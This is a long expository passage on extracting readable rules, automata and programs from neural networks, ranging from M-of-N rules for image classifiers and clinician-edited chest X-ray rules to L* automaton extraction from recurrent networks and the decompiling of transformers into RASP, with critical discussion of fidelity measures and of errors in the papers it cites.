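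Their example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The top rule for an output of 0 is that a certain unit in the second hidden layer has an activation of at most −0.372. This happens when the activation of a unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746. The lower range corresponds to both inputs being 0, and the upper range to both being 1. A reader can follow the calculation through the layers, but would learn just as much from being told only that the output is 0 when the inputs are equal.

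The main experiment used 1,000 artificial examples with ten features, only two of which affected the answer. Five network designs reached an accuracy of 95.1% to 96.3%, and the extracted rules reached 92.6% to 94%. When Trieu and Son made the answer depend on three features, the networks scored 90.3% to 92.3% and the rules 80.7% to 83.4%, widening the gap from about two percentage points to about nine.

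Trieu and Son measure fidelity by comparing the accuracy of the rules with that of the network. Fidelity usually means the share of examples on which the two agree, and they can disagree often even when their accuracies are similar. If the network is right 96.3% of the time and the rules 94%, they agree on 97.7% of the examples when the rules repeat all of the network's errors and add a few. If they never make the same error, they agree on only 90.3%. For the best rules on the harder task, agreement could be anywhere from 75.3% to 91.5%.

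The rules were useful for engineering. They suggested that only a few of the 128 hidden units mattered much on the harder task, and a network with ten hidden units did about as well. They are less promising as explanations for the public, because the program grows in proportion to the network and Trieu and Son accept that it may be hard to inspect by eye. Their network also had only ten inputs, compared with 228 in the 1993 promoter network, although Towell and Shavlik had the advantage of starting from the biologists' rules.

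### How high fidelity can mislead

Even when measured properly, a high fidelity score does not show that a simple model contains whatever makes the network it imitates predict well. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested this with linear surrogates, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

In one experiment, Eshbaugh compared models that predicted people's medical insurance costs. He scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The network scored 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. He then trained a linear surrogate to imitate the network. It matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the actual costs, worse than the linear model trained directly on them.

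This criticism is strongest when people use extracted rules to learn about the world, as Towell and Shavlik did when they questioned the importance of conformation. It is weaker when the aim is to explain what a network did, because accuracy is then irrelevant, as Zhou argued. Eshbaugh also did not test rules or decision trees, which can represent patterns that a linear model cannot.

Another of Eshbaugh's experiments is more worrying for individual explanations. He trained a network to predict Californian house prices using the middle 80% of the income range, then also tested it on homes with the lowest and highest incomes. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in the middle and at the top, but only 0.289 among the poorest 10%. A lender or insurer that measured fidelity only on typical customers would miss such a drop, and its explanations would be least reliable for its poorest customers.

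## Extracting rules from image classifiers

Every input to the promoter network meant something to a biologist, and its hidden units had names before training began. A network that classifies photographs has neither advantage, because its inputs are pixels and nobody decides in advance what its hidden units should respond to. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) tested how well rule extraction works on such networks in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*. d'Avila Garcez had also co-written the 2019 survey that recommended extraction for explainable AI.

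### Convolutional networks

The test used convolutional neural networks, whose basic component is the filter (or kernel), a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. On an evenly lit wall, the sum is 0. At an edge with bright pixels of 1 on the left and dark pixels of 0 on the right, the sum is 3. The sums form a new grid, the feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the image.

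Later layers apply their filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so they can respond to more complicated patterns, such as a wheel. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layers combine the maps into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Searching for rules one layer at a time

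Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe each unit with an M-of-N rule, the compact form that Towell and Shavlik used for DNA. The conditions refer to units in the layer below. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold that turns the unit into a yes-or-no statement. The method picks the threshold with the highest information gain, which means that knowing whether the unit is above it removes the most uncertainty about the network's answer.
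2. Choose a threshold for each input to the unit, this time to remove the most uncertainty about the unit itself. If the connecting weight is negative, negate the condition.
3. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights, largest first.
4. For every N, take the first N conditions and try every M. Keep the rule with the lowest loss.

Sorting the conditions eliminates nearly all of the search. A unit with 128 inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible sets of conditions, but only 128 of them consist of the first N in order, and trying every M from 1 to N for each set gives 8,256 rules. However, the method can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated.

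The loss of a rule R is:

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

The error E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree, so 1 − E is the rule's fidelity to that one unit. The complexity C depends on the rule's length when written without the M-of-N shorthand. For example, "2 of {P, Q, R}" becomes "P and Q, or P and R, or Q and R", which has six literals. An M-of-N rule expands to M × (N choose M) literals, where "N choose M" is the number of ways to pick M things from N. C is the logarithm of this length divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible with the unit's inputs, so it runs from 0 to 1. The number β sets how heavily the search penalises complexity.

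Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate this with a unit that has two inputs, with weights of 1 and −0.5, and a constant of 1 added to the sum. The unit is on if the total is positive. They test the rule "on if at least 1 of {x₁, not x₂}":

| x₁ | x₂ | Total | Unit | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | on | on |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | on | on |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | on | off |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | on | on |

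The rule is wrong in one of four cases, so its error E is 0.25. Written out, it has two literals, the most possible with two inputs, so its complexity C is 1. It is a bad rule because this unit is always on. The search also considers the rule "always on", which has zero error and zero complexity here.

A more realistic example comes from a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. One unit in its first layer receives a 5 × 5 patch of the picture, or 25 inputs. As the penalty rises, the search returns three different rules. The complexities and losses below follow from the definitions:

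| Rule | E | C | L if β = 0 | L if β = 0.1 | L if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 0.025 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.51 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.043 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.18 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The paper gives these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they are almost certainly fractions, which would make them 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. It also gives an error of 0.013% for the final layer of another network, but its table lists an accuracy of 98.7%, which means an error of 1.3%.

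Even a perfect rule for this unit would reveal very little about the network. The unit's information gain is 0.015, the highest that Odense and d'Avila Garcez found in that layer. The network chooses among ten kinds of clothing, so the initial uncertainty about its answer is about 3.3 bits, and knowing whether the unit is on removes less than 1% of that.

### Good rules for the last layer only

The main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and three networks with the same layout: two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and a final layer with one unit per digit. Odense and d'Avila Garcez trained two end to end, with different activation functions. In the third, they trained the lower layers as an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and then trained the final layer separately. They let the network compute the inputs to each layer, so errors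 in the rules for one layer could not affect the next.

In the networks trained end to end, only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate. Odense and d'Avila Garcez confirmed this on two more datasets:

| Dataset | Fidelity, no penalty | Fidelity, β = 0.1 | Complexity, no penalty | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
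| Olivetti (faces) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.03 | 0.024 |

Complexity is measured on a logarithmic scale, so the MNIST rules became much simpler than the change in their scores suggests. With 128 inputs, a "3 of 9" rule has a complexity of about 0.06, while a rule with a complexity of 0.7 would have more than 10²⁷ literals if written out. A small penalty therefore made the rules readable, with a loss of less than one percentage point.

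The 98.7% agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because each final unit stands for one digit and a rule that always output "no" would match it about 90% of the time. There are also ten such units, so if the rule for each is wrong on 1.3% of images, up to 13% of images could have at least one wrong rule.

The rules for the hidden layers were much worse. In the second layer, they had errors of around 6% at moderate complexity. In the 128-unit layer of the networks trained end to end, even very complex rules had a high error. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs to these units are individually too weak to include in the rule but together strong enough to change the result. Towell and Shavlik had attributed the errors in their promoter rules to the same effect.

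The autoencoder showed the opposite pattern. Its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than in the other two networks, but no rules, however complex, accurately described its final layer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez do not explain this. One plausible reason is that the lower layers had learned to reproduce digits rather than tell them apart, so the final layer had to combine weak evidence from many units. The paper's abstract counts autoencoders among the successes, which contradicts its results section.

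They concluded that extraction as a general-purpose method for explaining a network's internal logic "may be impossible", but they do not claim to have proved this. They tried only M-of-N rules with conditions taken in order of weight, and a more thorough search might find better ones. On small networks, they compared their rules with those from CORELS, a program that searches for optimal rule lists. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were at most about three percentage points more accurate, so the restricted search is probably not the main problem. CORELS ran out of memory on a promoter network with 25 hidden units, where the M-of-N rules matched the hidden units only 89% of the time.

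Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the network on 1,000 MNIST images that they had altered slightly to fool it. The network misclassified all of them, but with M-of-N rules in place of its final layer, 376 were classified correctly. The rules might therefore be a more robust classifier, but they disagreed with the network on at least 376 of the 1,000 images. Someone harmed by one of those mistakes would receive a rule that led to the right answer, which wouldn't explain why the network got it wrong.

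### ERIC and rules about filters

Even a short rule for the final layer is hard to use if its conditions are "unit 12 is above 0.4" and "unit 87 is below 1.1". Filters in the last convolutional layer are a more promising source of conditions, because many of them respond to things that people can recognise. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) bases its extraction method on these filters.

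ERIC first reduces each filter to on or off. It adds up the absolute values in the filter's feature map and counts the filter as on if the total is above the filter's average over all the training images. ERIC then uses a method similar to C4.5 to grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from which filters are on. Each path through the tree becomes a rule. A person names each filter in the rules after looking at the ten training images that activate it most strongly.

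Townsend and colleagues extracted rules from VGG16, a network with 512 filters in its last convolutional layer. They used photographs of five kinds of road scene, with three kinds in each test. The best result was for desert roads, forest roads and streets, where the network classified 94.7% of the test images correctly and a set of 25 rules about 33 filters classified 90.3% correctly. The worst was for driveways, forest roads and streets, where the network classified 90.9% correctly and the rules 69.6%.

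With names in place, one of the 25 rules reads:

IF crowd AND NOT grass THEN street

The network could identify streets this way because it only had to distinguish them from deserts and forests, where crowds are rare. Townsend and colleagues regard such rules as faithful to how the network works, even though a person would reason differently.

Townsend and colleagues also give examples of mistakes that the rules share with the network. In one, both classified a forest road as a desert road. The rule that applied requires grass and no tree trunks, treetops or other trees, but the photograph does show trees. "NOT tree trunk" only means that the tree trunk filter responded less than it does on average, and they suggest that there were too few trees to activate it. An engineer could learn something from this, but a driver who read that the car had found no trees would think that it had missed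 them altogether.

ERIC's rules begin at the last convolutional layer, so they don't explain how the network recognised a crowd. Townsend and colleagues tried to explain more of the network by extracting rules for up to six layers and linking them. Accuracy fell with each added layer and the number of conditions grew exponentially. This agrees with what Odense and d'Avila Garcez found, although the two methods produce different kinds of rules.

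### NeSyFOLD and the number of classes

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) uses the same approach with a different rule learner. Its rules state a default and its exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins", and often need fewer conditions than a decision tree. The learner goes through a list of rules in order, and a separate program prints the reasons for each answer.

They also retrained the networks with Elite BackProp, a training method that associates each class with a few filters that respond strongly. This table shows the fidelity of the rules, with the total number of conditions in brackets:

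| Images | Network accuracy before retraining | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% (52) | 93% (28) | 93% (12) |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82% (118) | 85% (49) | 87% (16) |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% (171) | 67% (131) | 70% (30) |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% (208) | 46% (131) | 49% (65) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) |

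Padalkar and colleagues took ERIC's figures from the papers on ERIC because its code is proprietary, so the methods they compared were not applied to the same trained networks.

NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter, but they do not solve the problem of scale. With ten kinds of room, their predictions differ from the network's on more than half the images. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes require more filters, and the method loses information by reducing each filter to on or off. They think the ten-room set was especially hard because its images have few distinct edges. Traffic signs have clear edges, and the network classifies 98% of them correctly, yet even after retraining, the rules' predictions differ from the network's for about one sign in seven. This rate of agreement varied by about 13 percentage points either way across five training runs.

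Retraining shortened the rules considerably and usually raised their fidelity, so it may appeal to developers who have not yet released a system. It does not help explain a decision already made, because the rules describe the retrained network, and the network that made the decision may have used different filters.

In the Tempe crash, an extracted rule might have shown whether the classifier relied on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. But NeSyFOLD's rules disagreed with the network on 17% of photographs of desert roads, driveways and highways, and a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road is a much rarer sight than anything in that test.

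### How a filter gets its name

Naming filters by hand can be difficult. Townsend and colleagues named one filter "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. Another filter's images had something in the centre: a car in two of them, a lake in a third and planks of wood in a fourth. They named this filter "TreesMisc" and suggested that the network might have found a regularity for which people have no word.

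Padalkar and colleagues automated the process with photographs in which people had labeled every pixel with the object it belongs to. For each filter, their program takes the ten photographs that activate it most strongly and keeps only the regions where the filter responds. It then calculates what share of those regions each kind of object fills. If the shares are 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, and the program accepts anything within 0.1 of the top share, it names the filter "cabinets1 door1". This calculation favors large objects, because a bed or a wall can fill most of a region even when the filter is responding to something small in front of it.

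To test the names, the researchers took images that the rules had classified correctly and checked whether the named object was visible where the filter responded. If a name listed several objects, only one had to be visible. The names did better when the program accepted a wider range of scores, which is unsurprising because each name then listed more objects. The test also had two omissions that matter for accountability. It left out images that the rules got wrong, which are the ones people ask about, and it did not check whether a filter for beds, for example, stays off when there is no bed.

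An invented example shows the damage a wrong name can do. Suppose that a filter responds to glossy white surfaces, but all ten of its strongest images show bathtubs, so it gets the name "bathtub". The network then classifies a bedroom with a glossy white wardrobe as a bathroom, and the extracted rule gives the same answer for the same reason:

IF bathtub AND NOT bed THEN bathroom

The rule is perfectly faithful because its output matches the network's whatever the filter is called. But a reader will still conclude that the network mistook the wardrobe for a bathtub. An engineer might then add more pictures of bathtubs to the training data, which could make the fault worse. Measuring fidelity cannot reveal a naming error like this, because it compares only outputs, which the name does not affect.

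According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), neuro-symbolic models often predict well even though some of their symbols mix unrelated concepts, so high accuracy does not show that each symbol stands for a single concept. Symbols are easier to name when there are only a few candidate concepts. In an experiment in *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025), a network read a 3 × 3 grid in which handwritten digits stood for X, O and blank. The researchers could check whether each of its three output units responded consistently to one of these before they named it. Filters in a photograph classifier are harder to name because nobody can list everything they might respond to.

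### A doctor edits the rules

In the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, the models relied on people to spot fluid around the lungs in an X-ray. In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect this fluid (pleural effusion) directly from the image. They then completed the neurosymbolic cycle by extracting rules from the network, having a clinician revise them, and training a new network.

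The researchers trained VGG16 with Elite BackProp on 400 chest X-rays and kept 80 more for validation. Half of each set showed an effusion. To name the filters, they located nine parts of the chest with a second network, corrected its mistakes by hand, and matched each filter to the part where it usually responded. Only 99 of the 512 filters met their criteria for an interpretable location.

ERIC produced a small tree that used five filters. One corresponded to the upper mediastinum (the space between the lungs above the heart), one to the outline of the heart and two to the right collarbone. The fifth had no clear location. The clinician removed the fifth filter and both collarbone filters, then added a filter for each hilum, the area where blood vessels and airways enter a lung.

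| Stage | Accuracy | Fidelity to the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% | |
| Extracted rules, five filters | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| Edited rules, four filters | 94.8% | not given |
| New network trained on the edited rules | 93.8% | not given |

The figures for the rules must come from the 400 training images, because accuracy on 80 images can change only in steps of 1.25 percentage points. The edit therefore raised the number of correct answers from 378 to 379. The new network's 93.8% is 75 of the 80 validation images. These differences are too small to show that one version is better than another, but the clinician made the rules more sensible without any obvious loss of accuracy.

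The edited rules no longer explain the original network, because the clinician chose filters by whether they ought to matter, not by whether they predicted the network's answers. In Zhou's terms, the edit serves the goal of building a readable system that decides well. If a hospital had already used the original network on a patient, giving her the edited rules would hide the collarbone filters.

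It is also uncertain how much the original network depended on those filters. Ngan and colleagues found that the upper mediastinum filter alone gave the right answer for 91.8% of the training images, and the heart filter alone for 89.5%. When filters carry nearly the same information, quite different trees can imitate the network equally well, so the tree ERIC builds may not reflect what the network relies on. To find out, someone would have to switch off individual filters in the network and see which decisions change.

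Ngan and colleagues switched off whole groups of filters. A network that learned from the original reached almost the same accuracy with only the filters for the heart, the hila and the upper mediastinum left on. The original network's accuracy fell to 54.8%, close to guessing, with only those for the collarbones and the costophrenic angles. Ngan and colleagues treat the second group as less relevant anatomically, which is odd because the costophrenic angles are the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid first collects when a patient is upright and where radiologists routinely look for it. The network may have ignored these angles, or the filters may have been mislabelled. The locating network was least accurate at labelling the hila and the costophrenic angles.

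A location is also not much of an explanation. One of the edited rules reads:

IF NOT upper mediastinum AND left hilum AND NOT right hilum THEN effusion

Every patient has all three, so readers can't understand the rule without knowing what it means for each filter to be on. Ngan and colleagues compared the filters with standard measurements of image texture. Both hilum filters respond more strongly in healthy patients, because fluid makes the area look more uniform. The rule therefore seems to describe someone whose right lung looks abnormal but whose left lung doesn't. A doctor could check that against the X-ray, but only with the researchers' notes.

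### Whether the new network follows the edited rules

The collarbone filters may have had the same problem as the asthma rule. The position of the collarbones in an X-ray depends partly on whether the patient was standing or lying down, and very sick patients are more likely to be lying down. If that was why the filters helped, a network that used them could fail in a hospital that positions patients differently. Ngan and colleagues do not investigate this, but no one would have suspected the problem from an accuracy score alone.

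Removing the collarbones from the rules does not guarantee that the new network will ignore the collarbones. In the 2023 experiment, the new network learned to reproduce the answers of the edited rules. It could use any features of the image that led to the same answers, including features the clinician had rejected.

Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Distillation into Convolutional Neural Networks* by adding a narrow layer to the new network, with only as many filters as the clinician had approved. They also extended the training objective to make each filter respond in the same places as its approved counterpart in the original network. With four approved filters, the new network had 14.7 million parameters instead of 33.6 million. The paper gives its fidelity as 99.3% in the abstract but 96.3% in the introduction. This is a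 more convincing way to implement a clinician's edit, because all the information has to pass through the approved filters, but it still depends on those filters being named correctly.

Filters are sometimes misnamed. The 2023 paper assigns the two rejected filters to the right collarbone, while the 2024 paper shows what appears to be the same tree and assigns them to the left. The filters, rules and fidelity are the same under either name. The error did no harm here because the clinician rejected both filters, but confusing the left and right lung in a rule about fluid could matter a great deal.

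*From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface in which doctors can add or remove a filter and see the effect on accuracy. The paper argues that the difficulty of interpreting these networks has limited their use in medicine, but it cites a survey of 690 radiologists in which the biggest barriers to adopting AI were doubts about its benefits and advertised performance, and worries about extra work. Among those who used AI to help with diagnosis, 82% considered its results reliable, but only 25% said it had reduced their workload. Reviewing rules would take more of their time.

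### Larger vision models

VGG16 dates from 2014, and many newer vision systems use transformers, the design behind large language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains why convolutional networks are better suited to rule extraction. Each filter in a convolutional network detects one pattern anywhere in the image, so it is a natural candidate for a symbol in a rule. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and updates each patch with information from all the others, so it has no equivalent set of pattern detectors.

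In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add a layer that converts what the transformer has computed about the patches into on-or-off units, and train it so that each unit responds to one visual concept. The idea comes from sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity with units that are mostly off. Rules can then refer to these units as NeSyFOLD's rules refer to filters. As with Elite BackProp, the rules explain a system modified to be explainable. To explain an existing transformer, Padalkar and Gupta would also have to show that it makes the same decisions without the new layer.

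Other recent work tries to reduce the information loss in convolutional networks. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train filters whose outputs are close to on or off, so rounding them loses little information. They report rule sets 53% smaller than those of earlier methods, with accuracy about 9% higher and only about 3% below that of the original networks. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) groups filters with similar feature maps before learning rules. This could help with the chest X-rays, because a rule about a group would not depend on an arbitrary choice between filters that carry the same information.

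d'Avila Garcez now expects more from networks that learn from images and text together than from large language models alone, because one kind of data can help to establish what the other refers to. In principle, such a network could supply names for its own visual features from a much larger vocabulary than nine parts of the chest. He still calls this a major challenge.

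## Extracting automata and programs from small sequence models

The loan network always receives three inputs, and an image classifier always receives the same number of pixels, but a network that reads text may receive five characters or five thousand. Its answer often depends on their order or number. Researchers therefore try to explain such networks by extracting automata or programs, which apply a fixed set of instructions to inputs of any length. The best results so far come from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

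### An automaton with two states

Suppose a network reads strings of 0s and 1s and should accept those with an even number of 1s. Changing any symbol changes the answer, so an ordinary if-then rule has to specify every position. For strings of 20 symbols, that takes 524,288 rules, one for each acceptable string. M-of-N rules would make the list much shorter, but neither list would cover a string of 21 symbols.

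A finite automaton has a fixed set of states, sometimes only two, and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It begins in a starting state and accepts a string if it ends in one of the states marked as accepting.

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | no |

On the string 1001, the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays there for both 0s and returns to Even, so it accepts. It would handle a string of a million symbols the same way.

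### Querying a recurrent network

Recurrent neural networks, which were standard for language before transformers, also read one symbol at a time. After each symbol they update a state vector, a list of numbers that summarises the input so far. An automaton has a few separate states, but a state vector can have hundreds of values that vary continuously. In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed dividing the range of each value into equal intervals and treating each combination of intervals as a state. They demonstrated this on networks with eight values. With 50 values, even two intervals per value give more than a quadrillion combinations.

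In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav took a different approach, based on L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string is acceptable. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is right and, if it is not, requests a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

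For a network that has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, L\* would start with membership queries. The network accepts the empty string and the string 0 but rejects 1, so 1 must lead to a second state. It rejects 10 and accepts 11, so a 0 leaves the automaton in the second state and a 1 returns it to the start. L\* now has a next state for each symbol in both states and proposes the automaton in the table.

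Anyone who can run the network can answer a membership query. Nobody can answer an equivalence query by running it, because there are infinitely many strings to try. Weiss and colleagues get an approximate answer from a second, cruder automaton, which they build by grouping the network's state vectors. At first, all the vectors are in one group. They search for a string on which the two automata disagree, then run the network on it:

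- If the network contradicts the L\* automaton, the string is a counterexample, and L\* revises its proposal.
- If the network contradicts the cruder automaton, the grouping was too coarse, and they split a group.

They repeat this until the two automata agree or time runs out. The method is therefore eclectic, combining pedagogical and decompositional extraction. Every counterexample it finds is genuine, since the network itself has classified the string. However, the two automata can agree while both differ from the network. In one experiment, the search stopped at a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

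The method worked well on networks that had learned simple languages. It found the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. Weiss and colleagues also trained GRUs and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network, on random languages that require ten states. The automata extracted from the GRUs agreed with the networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. For one group of LSTMs, agreement was only 92% to 94%.

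### Faults in networks with perfect scores

Some of the most useful results came from networks that the method could not fully describe. One had learned to recognise simple email addresses and correctly classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, the method found that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It accepted "5x.nem" too. Testing random strings for 400 seconds revealed no such errors.

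The method never produced a usable automaton for this network. After about three minutes it generated one with 134 states, which did little better than guessing on the training examples, and then it ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

Another network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. After 9.5 seconds, L\* proposed an automaton that matched this task exactly. A developer who stopped there would have had a short, convincing but false explanation of the network. After another 85 seconds, the method found that the network accepted "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The final automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of sampled strings. It described the network much more faithfully, but few people could follow it.

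Both networks had scored 100% on test sets produced by the same generator as their training data, so the tests could easily have missed the same cases as the training data. The pneumonia researchers had a similar problem when they split their patients at random. Finding "25.net" required access to the network's state vectors, but one query is enough to confirm it.

### How attention works

Transformers keep a vector for every position in the text and use attention to pass information between positions, rather than compressing all the text so far into one state vector.

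An attention head does this. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that position and each one before it. It compares the query with each key to get a score, then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values. Equal scores give a plain average, while scores of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output consists mostly of the first value.

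Each layer of a transformer has one or more heads, followed by a small network that processes every position separately. The layer adds their outputs to the vector at each position and passes the sum to the next layer.

In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to these components. Its "select" operation determines which positions match, and its "aggregate" operation averages the information at those positions, so together they do what an attention head does. Lindner and colleagues later wrote Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformers. The field still lacked a decompiler, which would recover a program from a transformer that had learned its task from data.

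### Rewriting a transformer as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates a transformer into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP, then removes everything the transformer does not need.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the symbol and the position number at each point in the text. Each variable is a list with one entry for every possible symbol or position, so every entry has an obvious meaning. Many later variables are averages of these two and keep their labels. Townsend and colleagues, by contrast, had to guess what an image filter stood for when they named it "TreesMisc".

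Huang and colleagues proved that this translation can be exact, meaning that the program gives the same outputs as the transformer on every input. The proof depends on an assumption about layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector at a position before the next component uses it. Normally this step divides the vector by a measure of its own spread, which changes with the input. The assumption is that a fixed scaling factor would work as well:

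(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) × γ + β → (x − mean) × γ′ + β

Here x is the vector, γ and β are numbers learned in training, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ′ is the fixed replacement. With a fixed factor, the vector at each position remains a sum of contributions, one for each path information can take through the network, so each contribution can have its own variable.

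The resulting program becomes far too long to read as the transformer gains layers. It has 56 lines for a transformer with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 for one with four such layers. Each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so 2,000 reach the fourth layer. Each of the four heads there can compare any variable with any other, which takes 4 × 2,000 × 2,000, or 16 million, lines.

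### Pruning by intervention

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues replace one contribution in the transformer with a constant and observe whether the outputs change. A constant carries no information about the input, so if the outputs stay the same, the transformer was not relying on that contribution. Ngan and colleagues similarly switched off groups of filters in their X-ray network.

Testing 16 million lines one at a time would take too long. Huang and colleagues instead train an adjustable gate for each connection to minimise

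difference from the original outputs + λ × number of connections kept

where a larger λ produces a shorter program. They begin with whole components and write out separate paths only for those that survive. Finally, they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as "select the positions where the key equals the query".

They count a decompilation as successful if a program matches the transformer on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest such program. This is a fairly strict measure of fidelity, because the program and the transformer must agree at every position that counts towards the answer.

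### Finding the most frequent letter

In one task, the transformer reads a string of letters between a start marker and a separator, then names the most frequent letter. The extracted program has three lines, which amount to this:

1. Average all the symbols so far, with equal weights.
2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the markers.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that the letter with the highest score is the prediction.

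"banana" has eight symbols, including the two markers. The letter a makes up 3/8 of them, n makes up 2/8 and b makes up 1/8, so the answer is a.

The transformer with 16,201,616 lines and the one with 56 both reduced to these three. Huang and colleagues also trained ten transformers from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different arrangements of connections, but all ten transformers gave the same program.

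The program is slightly better at the task than the one-layer transformer it describes. The transformer gets 98.4% of the longest strings right, while the program's accuracy rounds to 100%. Something the program leaves out must therefore cause the transformer's errors. Like the promoter rules, the program explains successes better than mistakes.

### Copying a string

Another transformer had to copy a string in which no symbol occurs twice. Its program has two main steps:

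1. At each position, store the symbol from the position before.
2. Find the position whose stored symbol is the same as the current symbol, and output the symbol found there.

Suppose the string is DOG. The position of O stores D, and the position of G stores O. A special case for the separator makes the program output D first. The program then looks for the position that stores D, finds O there and outputs it. It finds G the same way, by looking for the position that stores O. No letter of the original string follows G, so the program outputs an end marker. Researchers had already found this mechanism in large language models, where they call it an induction head.

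A reader can use the program to predict where the transformer might fail. In FOOD, the two positions that store an O hold the letters O and D. After the first O, the program would give both letters the same weight, so it couldn't choose between them. Huang and colleagues measured how well the program matches the transformer only on strings without repeats, so someone would still have to test this prediction on the transformer itself.

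The program copied nearly every test string correctly but matched the transformer on only 94% of them. These figures are hard to reconcile, because the transformer's accuracy was above 99% at every length tested.

### How readable the programs are

A third program checks strings of brackets that may be nested up to four deep. The automata of Weiss and colleagues had to grow each time they learned a deeper level of nesting. The transformer's program uses proportions instead. It allows another opening bracket only if

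share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

Each sequence has exactly one start marker, so the program can use the marker's share as a unit for counting. After five opening and two closing brackets, the shares are 5/8 for opening brackets, 2/8 for closing brackets and 1/8 for the start marker. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 3/8, which is less than 4/8, so another opening bracket is allowed.

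This inequality does not appear in the program. Huang and colleagues worked it out by feeding sample inputs to an operation that they could not replace with a standard one. In the programs they published, standard operations replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of those that produce output scores and 19% of the small networks that process each position. A person has to interpret the rest from heatmaps or samples. The program for sorting numbers, for instance, relies on a table with a row and a column for each of 150 numbers. Huang and colleagues did the interpretation themselves and report no test of whether others can follow the programs.

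Making a program more readable could make it less faithful. Replacing tables with standard operations reduced the match for two of the published programs to 80% and 86%, below the 90% threshold they had met before.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, at least one transformer generalised, meaning that it got at least 90% right on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. They could decompile a transformer for each of those eight tasks, but not for the other three, which were adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeated symbols and deciding whether the number of 1s is even.

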